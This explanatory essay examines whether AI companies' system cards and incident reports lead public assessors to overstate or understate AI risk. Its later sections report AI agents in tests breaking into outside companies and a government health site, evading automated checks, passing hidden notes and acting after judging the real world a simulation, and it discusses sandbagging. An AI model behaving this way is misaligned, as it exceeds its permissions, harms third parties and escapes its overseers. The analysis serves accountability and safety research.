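# Do AI developers' own disclosures make AI risk look larger or smaller than it is?

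## How company evidence enters public assessments of AI risk

Much of what outsiders know about the dangers of advanced AI models comes from the companies that build them. A *developer disclosure* is anything such a company says about its models' abilities, dangers, safeguards or failures, whether voluntarily or because a law requires it. Governments and international panels use these disclosures when they estimate how dangerous AI is. The level of danger they report is the *assessed risk*, which can be higher or lower than the real level. *Inflation* means that the assessed risk is higher than full access to the evidence would support, and *deflation* means that it is lower.

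The best-known kind of disclosure is the *system card*, a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, abilities and safeguards. A *safeguard* is a measure meant to stop a capable model from doing harm, such as a filter that blocks requests about weapons or a rule that limits access to vetted customers.

System cards draw opposite complaints. Suppose a company reports in one that its tests could not rule out that the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that it has added filters and considers the model fit for release. A reader who suspects salesmanship objects that the warning advertises how powerful the model is. Another suspects a cover-up, because the company designed the tests, judged the results and approved the release itself. Both could be right, since the company may have overstated both what the model can do and how well the filters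 contain it.

### From a company's test to an international report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research on advanced AI, after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Several people or organizations handle a finding like that before it reaches an international report, and each can change it.

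Company evidence starts with a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, an internal test of whether a model can do something harmful, such as help to build a weapon or attack a network. Asking amateurs to make a pathogen would be irresponsible, so testers use stand-ins, such as exam questions about laboratory technique or a trial in which novices attempt a harmless procedure with and without the model. Bengio and colleagues describe errors at this stage that can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Models can answer many multiple-choice tests by using shortcuts, which raises their scores. They can also do worse in a test than they do elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging, and they have become better at telling a test from real use. Results also depend heavily on *elicitation*, the effort testers spend on getting a model to show its full ability through methods such as better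 prompts, extra tools or more attempts. Too little elicitation makes the model look weaker than it is, and the score alone does not show whether a low result came from a weak model or from testers stopping too early.

The company then summarizes the results in a few pages of a system card. It chooses which results to print and compares them with a danger threshold it wrote itself. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, notes in its preliminary report that nobody outside the companies verifies these thresholds. A company may report that it "could not rule out" a danger because the model has real skill in biology, or because a harmless model was given a test too weak to rule out much. The details that would show which explanation is right are often ones the company has good reason to withhold. A full record of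 a model's correct answers about pathogens would help people who want to misuse them, but a company could also give that reason to hide a sloppy test.

A government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, may also test the model. It can produce new evidence independently of the developer's own tests, but it needs the developer's cooperation over which version it sees, for how long, and whether the safeguards are on or off. According to the UN panel, government experts mainly receive the testing data that developers choose to share, even though laws now require some disclosures. Private evaluators also depend on developers' cooperation. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the developers Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, while questions remain about the state of the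 science and the field's independence.

Bengio and colleagues summarize this evidence in a sentence or two of an international report. They rightly keep the hedge, since without it the claim would be far stronger than the tests supported. But the phrase "multiple AI companies" covers several firms, models and test designs, so a reader can't tell from the sentence how close each model came to its threshold, how hard the testers tried, or whether anyone outside the company agreed. Bengio and colleagues also mention the companies' decision to add safeguards to illustrate heightened concern about weapons, so the decision itself now serves as evidence. It is some evidence, but a careful company might add safeguards on thin grounds, and so might a company that liked the publicity.

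### What the International AI Safety Report does with company material

Bengio and colleagues treat developers' greater knowledge of their own models, which they call "information asymmetries", as an obstacle to policy in itself. Developers know what data they used for training, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did in internal tests, but they leave much of this undisclosed. Bengio and colleagues grant that companies have legitimate reasons not to disclose training data, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but add that nondisclosure can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Nondisclosure matters for safety too. Researchers have found that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, so an auditor who cannot find out what data was used lacks a clue to what the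 model can do.

Outsiders cannot easily build a comparable model to test for themselves. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and if costs keep growing as they have since 2020, the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. An assessor who tests only public products therefore misses the newest and most capable systems, and has to rely on what the company says about them.

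Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the report's industry reviewers. Civil-society groups and a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations also reviewed it. The writers had full discretion over the content, and no listed writer gives an AI developer as an affiliation. Company reviewers can catch mistakes that outsiders would miss, but reviewing also lets companies argue for a softer or more impressive description of their own work.

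### The UN panel and its use of developer evidence

In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the UN panel said that AI companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them. The panel concluded that without rigorous independent assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

Within days, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden applied this warning to the panel itself. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel's claims about capability rest heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. They argued that if self-assessment is a structural weakness, a panel that relies on it should explain how it corrects for that weakness, and they found no such explanation.

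The panel writes that AI developers are "reportedly" using AI to generate 75% of their new code. The word "reportedly" marks the claim as secondhand, but the sentence does not identify which developer made it or how anyone counted the code. The panel then links the figure to a feedback loop that some forecasters expect to speed up progress and make loss of control more likely.

A longer example is the panel's box on cyberattack capabilities, which presents Anthropic's Mythos model as the latest high point. The panel reports that "a model" found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. The panel also reports that recent preview models succeeded on 83.1% of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws, up from 66.6% for the previous generation.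 It lists both results as equal bullet points, but the OpenBSD result deserves more trust because programmers can inspect the code and see whether the flaw exists, whoever announced it. The CyberGym score depends on how the testers set up the model and how many attempts they allowed, and the panel does not name the testers.

Public assessments can also introduce errors into company figures. In the same box, the panel writes that security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from roughly 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, and calls this a 1,000% surge, which would mean eleven times the old rate. The panel's own figures put the new rate at 14 to 21 times the old one. The error understates the increase, and it can be explained without appealing to anyone's incentives.

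Some of the panel's capability evidence comes from outside the companies, and the objection goes too far if it suggests otherwise. Tucker and colleagues cite the estimated doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The panel's chart of that trend uses measurements by METR, a non-profit evaluator, and its chart of overall capability uses an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that develops no frontier models. Both organisations need a developer's permission to test unreleased models, so METR can fairly be called "close to developers" at times, but this is still different from a company grading itself. The panel is also willing to discount company claims. In its economic chapter, it warns readers about "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about AI capabilities, especially where firms attribute layoffs to AI. A similar warning beside the benchmark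 scores would have answered part of the criticism.

The two international reports are also not independent of each other. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two of the senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, sit on the UN panel. The overlap is unsurprising in a small field, but it means that agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it appears, particularly where both rely on the same company tests.

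### The dispute over the panel's independence

The critics also worry about panel members' interests and the panel's funding. According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General picked 40 candidates from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Some have private-sector backgrounds, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology industry) but gives no amounts or conditions, and that it publishes no declarations of members' interests. They say explicitly that this is not evidence of capture, but they point out that other scientific bodies do more. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, and a standing committee of the Intergovernmental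 Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews confidential ones. According to a disclosure in the article, Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

The gap goes back to the panel's founding. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The resolution did not specify how the panel would get its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of member states sets such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless introduced the panel as "fully independent", a description that McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, thought needed more support.

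In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, for the British outlet Byline Times, that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose work it assesses. According to Ahmed, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. That acknowledgement is hard to reconcile with "fully independent", and it strengthens the case for published declarations. It does not show that anyone changed a finding, and it is little guide to the direction of any bias, since an investor in an AI company might want its products to sound formidable or might want regulators to stay calm.

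Tucker and colleagues suggest that the panel could overstate AI risk even without company funding. The panel gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it ranked its topics.

### Four things a disclosure can misstate

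People arguing about whether companies exaggerate tend to mix different kinds of claims. A company can misstate a model's capability, its tendency to misbehave, the strength of its safeguards, or the harm it has already done.

Capability scores measure what a model can do when someone tries to get it to perform a task. They can entirely miss a model's tendency to misbehave when nobody has asked for harm, such as by breaking an instruction or deceiving its users. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

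How a company describes an incident strongly affects public assessments of AI risk. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release for its first thematic brief, draws two lessons from the break-in. The immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and the graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. A developer that mentioned only the first lesson could report every fact about the intrusion correctly and still lead readers to underestimate the risk from how its models tend to behave.

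Company statements about safeguards are often taken to apply more widely than they do. A system card may accurately describe the filters on a public product while the same model runs inside the company without them. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Fortune that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

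Harm already done should be the easiest of the four to check, because victims, such as a firm whose servers were broken into, can publish their own accounts. But misuse of AI is harder to see from outside, since the traces are often in the developer's own logs. The growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks that Bengio and colleagues summarise comes partly from security analyses by AI companies.

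Overstating capability, misbehaviour or past harm raises assessed risk, overstating safeguards lowers it, and a single document can do both. For example, a company's system card might report that its model succeeds in 40% of attempted network break-ins and that its filter stops 99% of malicious requests. In this example, full access to the evidence would show that the 40% came from practice networks with no defenders, and that the model succeeds in 20% of attempts against defended networks. It would also show that the testers tried the filter only on plainly worded requests, and that the filter stops 90% of malicious requests when people rephrase them.

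The expected number of successful attacks is the number of malicious requests, times the share that gets past the filter, times the success rate of those that do. For 10,000 requests, the card's figures give 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 40 successful attacks, while the full evidence gives 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.2 = 200. The card's estimate is a fifth of the estimate from the full evidence, even though the card doubles the success rate. If thieves stole the model and ran it without the filter, the card's figures would give 4,000 successful attacks and the full evidence 2,000. The card therefore understates the danger of ordinary misuse and overstates the danger of theft.

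### Four views of the companies' motives

Critics and defenders of the companies disagree about which of these errors is common, and they argue mostly from the companies' motives. Some think firms play danger down because an alarming finding can lead to regulation, lawsuits and a delayed launch. Others think firms exaggerate it, because a frightening product sounds valuable and talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. A third group thinks firms stress danger to shape the rules meant to constrain them in their own favour, a form of *regulatory capture*. Still others think the warnings are mostly sincere.

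## The view that firms play danger down

Developers have several reasons to avoid admitting that a model is dangerous. Their own safety policies call for stronger safeguards once a model crosses a danger threshold, and building them can delay a launch. An admission also gives regulators a reason to write rules, and it gives anyone the model harms a document to quote in court. A company that is lobbying against a safety bill also won't want to give the bill's supporters examples. Staff decide whether to run one more test, how to word a borderline result and when to tell people about an accident. If they lean slightly towards the choice that suits the company each time, the assessed risk will end up too low, even if nobody lies.

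Disclosing a danger can hurt a developer. After OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 15 American states told the company to preserve its documents and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). By late August OpenAI had also paused some model work and delayed its Astra model (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue for more openness in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, but concede that a developer may attract public or regulatory scrutiny by revealing how little human oversight its internal models have. Publishing only a summary doesn't remove the risk, because regulators may still dislike what is in the confidential version.

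A motive doesn't show that companies act on it, so the case has to rest on what they have published and when.

### How a weak test becomes a reassuring result

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model could break into a corporate network. It builds a practice network, gives the model some tools and one attempt at each task, and decides beforehand that a score of 50% would be worrying. The model scores 15%. On some tasks it stops early, and on others it finds the answer but writes it in a format the marking program rejects.

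The testers write in their notes that the model scored 15% with these tools and one attempt. In the system card, the company writes that the model stayed below the threshold. At the launch, a spokesperson tells reporters that the model has no dangerous hacking ability, and an official summary repeats the claim. These later accounts leave out the test conditions and treat a failure to find the ability as evidence that the model lacks it. A criminal with access to the model would not keep to those conditions. He could fix the format, tell the model to carry on, add better tools and run it all night.

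*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on governing AI that can attack computer systems, points out that, as a matter of logic, a provider's capability evaluation sets a lower bound on what the model can do, and that it is a mistake to treat it as an upper bound. It recommends that providers publish the result as a lower bound, along with the test conditions, so that others know what the testers did not try.

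The gap between a model's measured and real abilities can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites work by METR in which the way testers elicited a model's abilities affected results on certain tasks much more than the model version did.

Part of the gap is arithmetic. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 15% chance of success per try therefore has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. Allowing several attempts is clearly the fairer measure for hacking, because the attacker can see which attempt worked. It is less clearly fair for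 a biological procedure, because a novice with eight sets of instructions may not know which one is right.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, cited the DeepMind case and a similar one at Anthropic in a June 2025 review of the dangerous-capability results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published. On part of a research engineering benchmark, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, though it had earlier scored 0.51 in METR's. Anthropic's next model scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, so the gap between the two testers' results was about ten times the gain from the new model. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman also says his elicitation examples are cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison.

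A negative result is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability when the test is more likely to catch that ability in a model that has it. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability, and the test never gives a false alarm. If the test catches a real ability 90% of the time, a negative result lowers the assessor's estimate to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If it catches a real ability only 30% of the time, the estimate falls to 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%. The company could describe the result in the same words in its system card in both cases.

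Readers rarely get enough information to choose between those two numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which marks developers' written safety policies against a checklist, gives one policy half marks for its treatment of elicitation. The developer named suitable methods, such as extra training and access to tools, but gave no evidence that its efforts would match a real attacker's.

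Tests can understate danger without anyone sabotaging them. Better elicitation takes skilled staff and time just before a launch, and it can only raise the measured danger. A team can stop when its model scores just under the threshold, but will naturally check for marking errors when the model scores just over it. Because of this uneven checking, too many models will pass even if the teams are honest.

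Companies don't always play danger down, though. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that it runs its hacking tests with its usual filters off to find out the most its models can do. The tests behind the break-in could even have made the models look too strong. The agents went to Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks, and a score that counts a copied solution as a success overstates the skill the task was meant to measure. The same score also would not have reflected the agents' more alarming ability to get out of a closed test environment and into another company's servers.

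### Conclusions that the results do not support

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that even when the companies published results, they mostly didn't explain why those results meant a model was safe, or what result would have changed their minds.

One of his examples is OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI published results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It described the first as nearly saturated, meaning that models were scoring too high for the test to tell them apart. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still placed the model below its "high" risk threshold, which a model crosses if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of that ability, but it didn't explain why it judged them to be below the threshold.

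Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 is another example. Anthropic treated performance on three practice networks as one of its key indicators of catastrophic hacking risk, yet it wrote only that Opus 4 generally did better on them than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three. Anthropic concluded that it had ruled out dangerous ability, but it did not make clear what result would have been worrying.

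Both conclusions could still have been right. A model that answers questions better than a virologist might still be unable to guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure, and a practice network is easier to break into than one with people defending it. Stein-Perlman himself thought that Google DeepMind's hacking results were low enough to suggest that its model was safe. But a public body that repeated the companies' conclusions was relying on a judgement it could not inspect. Readers also can't tell from a missing argument whether the company was hiding something or just writing in a hurry.

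Claims about how models behave when nobody asks them to cause harm are even harder to support. System cards now often include an *alignment assessment*, in which the developer tests whether a model deceives people, breaks rules or works against its instructions. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, argued in 2026 that these assessments are less reliable than system cards make them sound, and events that summer support its argument.

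Serious misbehaviour can matter even when it is very rare. In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the open internet. It found six runs, about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Someone who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic found them because it knew what to look for after OpenAI reported a similar problem shortly before. Any alignment assessment that Anthropic published before it found the six runs could not have included them.

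The models' behaviour also depended on whether they treated the situation as real. In one run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model wrote in its reasoning that its planned action would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead. This complicates assessment, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test and worse when it mistakes the real world for one.

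A developer that counts misbehaviour with automated checks may undercount it. METR and Redwood Research independently examined the Hugging Face break-in and, according to The Next Web, found that the agents got past automated checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face but made less effort to avoid being noticed by people.

### Four incidents and when the public heard of them

Incidents test the view better than system cards do because they have dates. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, three cases from 2026 are well enough documented to compare. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past blocks on a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, and Google's Gemini broke into three companies. The Anthropic and Google break-ins happened during hacking tests run by an outside firm, Irregular, in which someone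 had left an internet connection open by mistake.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own accounts of the Hugging Face and Claude cases. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds the date Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The Medicare dates come from Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) and from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) gives the main dates for the Google case.

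| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | Who made it public, and when | Dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Staff saw agents reach the internet in late May and got an alert on 27 June. The company linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI named its own models on 21 July | OpenAI; The Record |
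| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | Australia's prime minister, by 24 September | Information Age; Health Tech World |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic on 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google and three companies | May | Late July | *The Wall Street Journal*, with Google's confirmation on 18 September | Sabin |

### Did the companies simply find out late?

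Anthropic's disclosure was late almost entirely because it discovered the incidents late. It began its search on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, and a company set on playing danger down would have done so.

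Google also found out late, and then said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. It did tell the three companies and federal authorities, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, but it confirmed the story only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said the break-ins did not warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reported that Google compared them to a "bug bounty", a scheme in which companies reward outsiders for finding security flaws. The comparison is poor, because companies that offer bug bounties have invited people to look.

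Google had a better argument. It did not count the incidents as misalignment because Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. But if models often stop in such situations, assessors need to know about those cases too, or they cannot tell how often models carry on.

The delay in the Medicare case had several causes. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the agent's first access on 18 June to OpenAI's message on 10 September. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, so late discovery explains at most 55 of those days. The company attributed the remaining 29 or more to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.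 It then sent its warning to a public mailbox for security tips, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, a delay for which the Australian government is partly responsible.

Legislators have set shorter limits for comparable reports. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that a Californian law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. OpenAI's fact-checking in the Medicare case took about twice as long as the longest of these limits, though it isn't clear that either rule covered that case, in which OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records.

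Six days after emailing the Australian agency, OpenAI published a new framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, with six examples. They did not include the Medicare case, a break-in at a government website. According to Tom's Hardware, the framework puts cases that affect outside parties on what OpenAI calls a "Slow Track". This is an ordinary reason for the omission, since security researchers routinely hold back details until a system's owner can fix it. Still, anyone who took the six examples as the full record would not have known about the break-in.

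Whether OpenAI acted quickly in the Hugging Face case depends on where one starts counting. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public the next day. But eight weeks earlier, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission and passing notes on an improvised message board. On-call staff traced an alert on 27 June to the same kind of activity and let the test continue. OpenAI accepts that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and adds that the leaders responsible for incidents did not see how much the agents' communication mattered. If so, staff had the evidence but the company failed to put it together, which is closer to carelessness than to concealment.

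Companies are also partly responsible for finding out late. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring its test logs as they came in would have helped it find the problem sooner, and it started searching only after OpenAI's announcement. A company that looks less has less to disclose, so people judge the risk to be lower, just as they would if the company had found the incidents and hidden them. The difference between not looking and hiding matters mainly for judging the company's honesty.

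### Partial accounts, and cases that outsiders found

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in came out in stages. Its first statement, on 21 July, called the findings preliminary and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). It did not mention the signs from May and June. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that by 24 July executives at other AI companies were demanding more information, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that agents had also used exposed login details to get into four accounts on other services.

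In that report, published on 26 August, OpenAI disclosed, among other things, that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, inside OpenAI. It also admitted that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. Investigations take time, and no company trying to minimise the incident would have volunteered the admission about training. Still, anyone who assessed the incident in July from OpenAI's statement would have underestimated it.

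The table includes only cases that became public. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It promised its reporting framework at the same time and published the six examples later that month, after outsiders had embarrassed it.

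Anthropic's is the only one of the five cases, counting the wiki, in which the company spoke publicly before anyone outside it did. The sample is small and far from random, since journalists are more likely to write about cases that a company kept to itself. The cases do show that a public body relying on what OpenAI and Google chose to publish would have learned the facts weeks late.

### From denying the ability to trusting the safeguards

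Defenders of the companies can point out that several no longer deny the danger that critics accused them of hiding. Since mid-2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. Until then, companies had argued that their models were too weak to help someone make a weapon much more easily. They now argue that a model may be strong enough to help, but that filters stop users from getting that help and security stops thieves from taking the model.

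These admissions count against the simplest version of the view, in which companies deny whatever they can. They are weaker evidence than they might have been, because they came when denial was getting difficult. Once a model beats experts on most of a company's own biology tests, as o3 did, the company can't easily argue that the model is harmless.

Whether the downplaying has ended depends on how well the companies support their new claims. They have to show that the filters withstand determined attempts to bypass them, and that nobody can steal the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up.

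Stein-Perlman looked at these claims a few months after his first review. He thought OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had published decent evidence that their filters were fairly robust. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its own, and xAI had written that it used "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

The claims about security were weaker. Anthropic wrote that it was well protected against most attackers, but its standard excluded employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic added this exception shortly before it was due to meet the standard, and Stein-Perlman suspected that it could not have met the old version. The exception also matters for outside attackers, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's access. xAI claimed, without justification, that its security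 would stop a motivated thief who wasn't working for a government. Stein-Perlman found this very implausible.

So some of the optimism does seem to have moved from the models' abilities to the safeguards. If a company's testers fail to break a filter, they have shown only that they could not break it with the methods and time they had. Stopping the tests early makes safeguards look stronger than they are, just as it makes a dangerous model look weak.

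Some of the new claims are easier to check than the old ones. Anyone with an account can try to get past the filter on a public product, and failures tend to become known. Claims about security are harder to check because publishing the details would help thieves, so outsiders mostly have to take the company's word.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also switched off their usual filters for the tests in which the 2026 incidents happened. Both companies wrote afterwards that the protections on their public products would have caught or blocked the behaviour. That may well be true, but it gives little reassurance about internal use, which according to Delaney and colleagues goes on for weeks or months before any public release. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in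 was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would never have had a system card.

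## The view that firms exaggerate danger to sell, raise money and distract

Other critics think AI companies instead exaggerate danger, both to make their products sound powerful and worth buying and to distract from present harm. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made both complaints in an April 2026 BBC article called *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She also said the companies wanted people to worry about a machine that destroys humanity and overlook environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, made the commercial argument that a warning of extinction also advertises the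 technology's power.

Some AI companies accuse each other of exaggerating danger. When Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "fear-based marketing". He compared it to building a bomb and then offering to sell a $100 million shelter to the people underneath, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He also conceded that some of the safety concerns were real.

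*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, sets out the distraction argument at more length. According to Kayser-Bril, cigarette executives met in December 1953 and chose to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them, and even the nuclear industry played down its catastrophes. He argues that AI executives do something new by pointing to enormous future threats. In 2023, European lawmakers were negotiating rules on present problems such as discrimination. He argues that the executives' warnings made those problems look small and made the companies look like the only ones who could control the technology.

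The contrast with tobacco can support either side. If no earlier industry thought it could profit by calling its own product deadly, AI executives may have found a new sales tactic, or their warnings may not be a tactic at all. The dates also fit poorly with a strategy that began in 2023. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium kept to it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed that letter. Two months later they signed a shorter statement about extinction risk, which did not ask anyone to stop.

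The commercial argument depends on three claims that can be tested separately: that warnings make people think a model is more capable, that this impression brings in customers or investors, and that companies know it and act on it.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

People who make this argument often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI published a paper and a version less than a tenth of the full size, but withheld the full model, saying it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. The company described the decision as an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. Many headlines reduced this to an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity while preventing them from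 checking its claims.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. In August two computer scientists from Brown University also published their own copy of the full model, which they said anyone could reproduce for about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released its own full model in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also cited Cornell University research in which people found the model's writing fairly credible.

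In hindsight, the fear looks too strong for GPT-2, though the kinds of misuse OpenAI listed did become common once better models existed. The episode is a weaker example of marketing. The warning couldn't have sold a product, because OpenAI had no commercial one until 2020. OpenAI did need money. It set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft that July, but nobody has shown that the GPT-2 announcement helped. Some of the exaggeration also came from the press, whose headlines were more alarming than the announcement.

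### Do warnings make a model look more capable?

No published experiment seems to test directly whether a developer's warning makes people think its model is more capable or worth more money. Researchers could run one fairly easily by showing people the same model with and without the warning, then asking how capable they think it is and what they would pay for it.

The closest evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential items raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first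 experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

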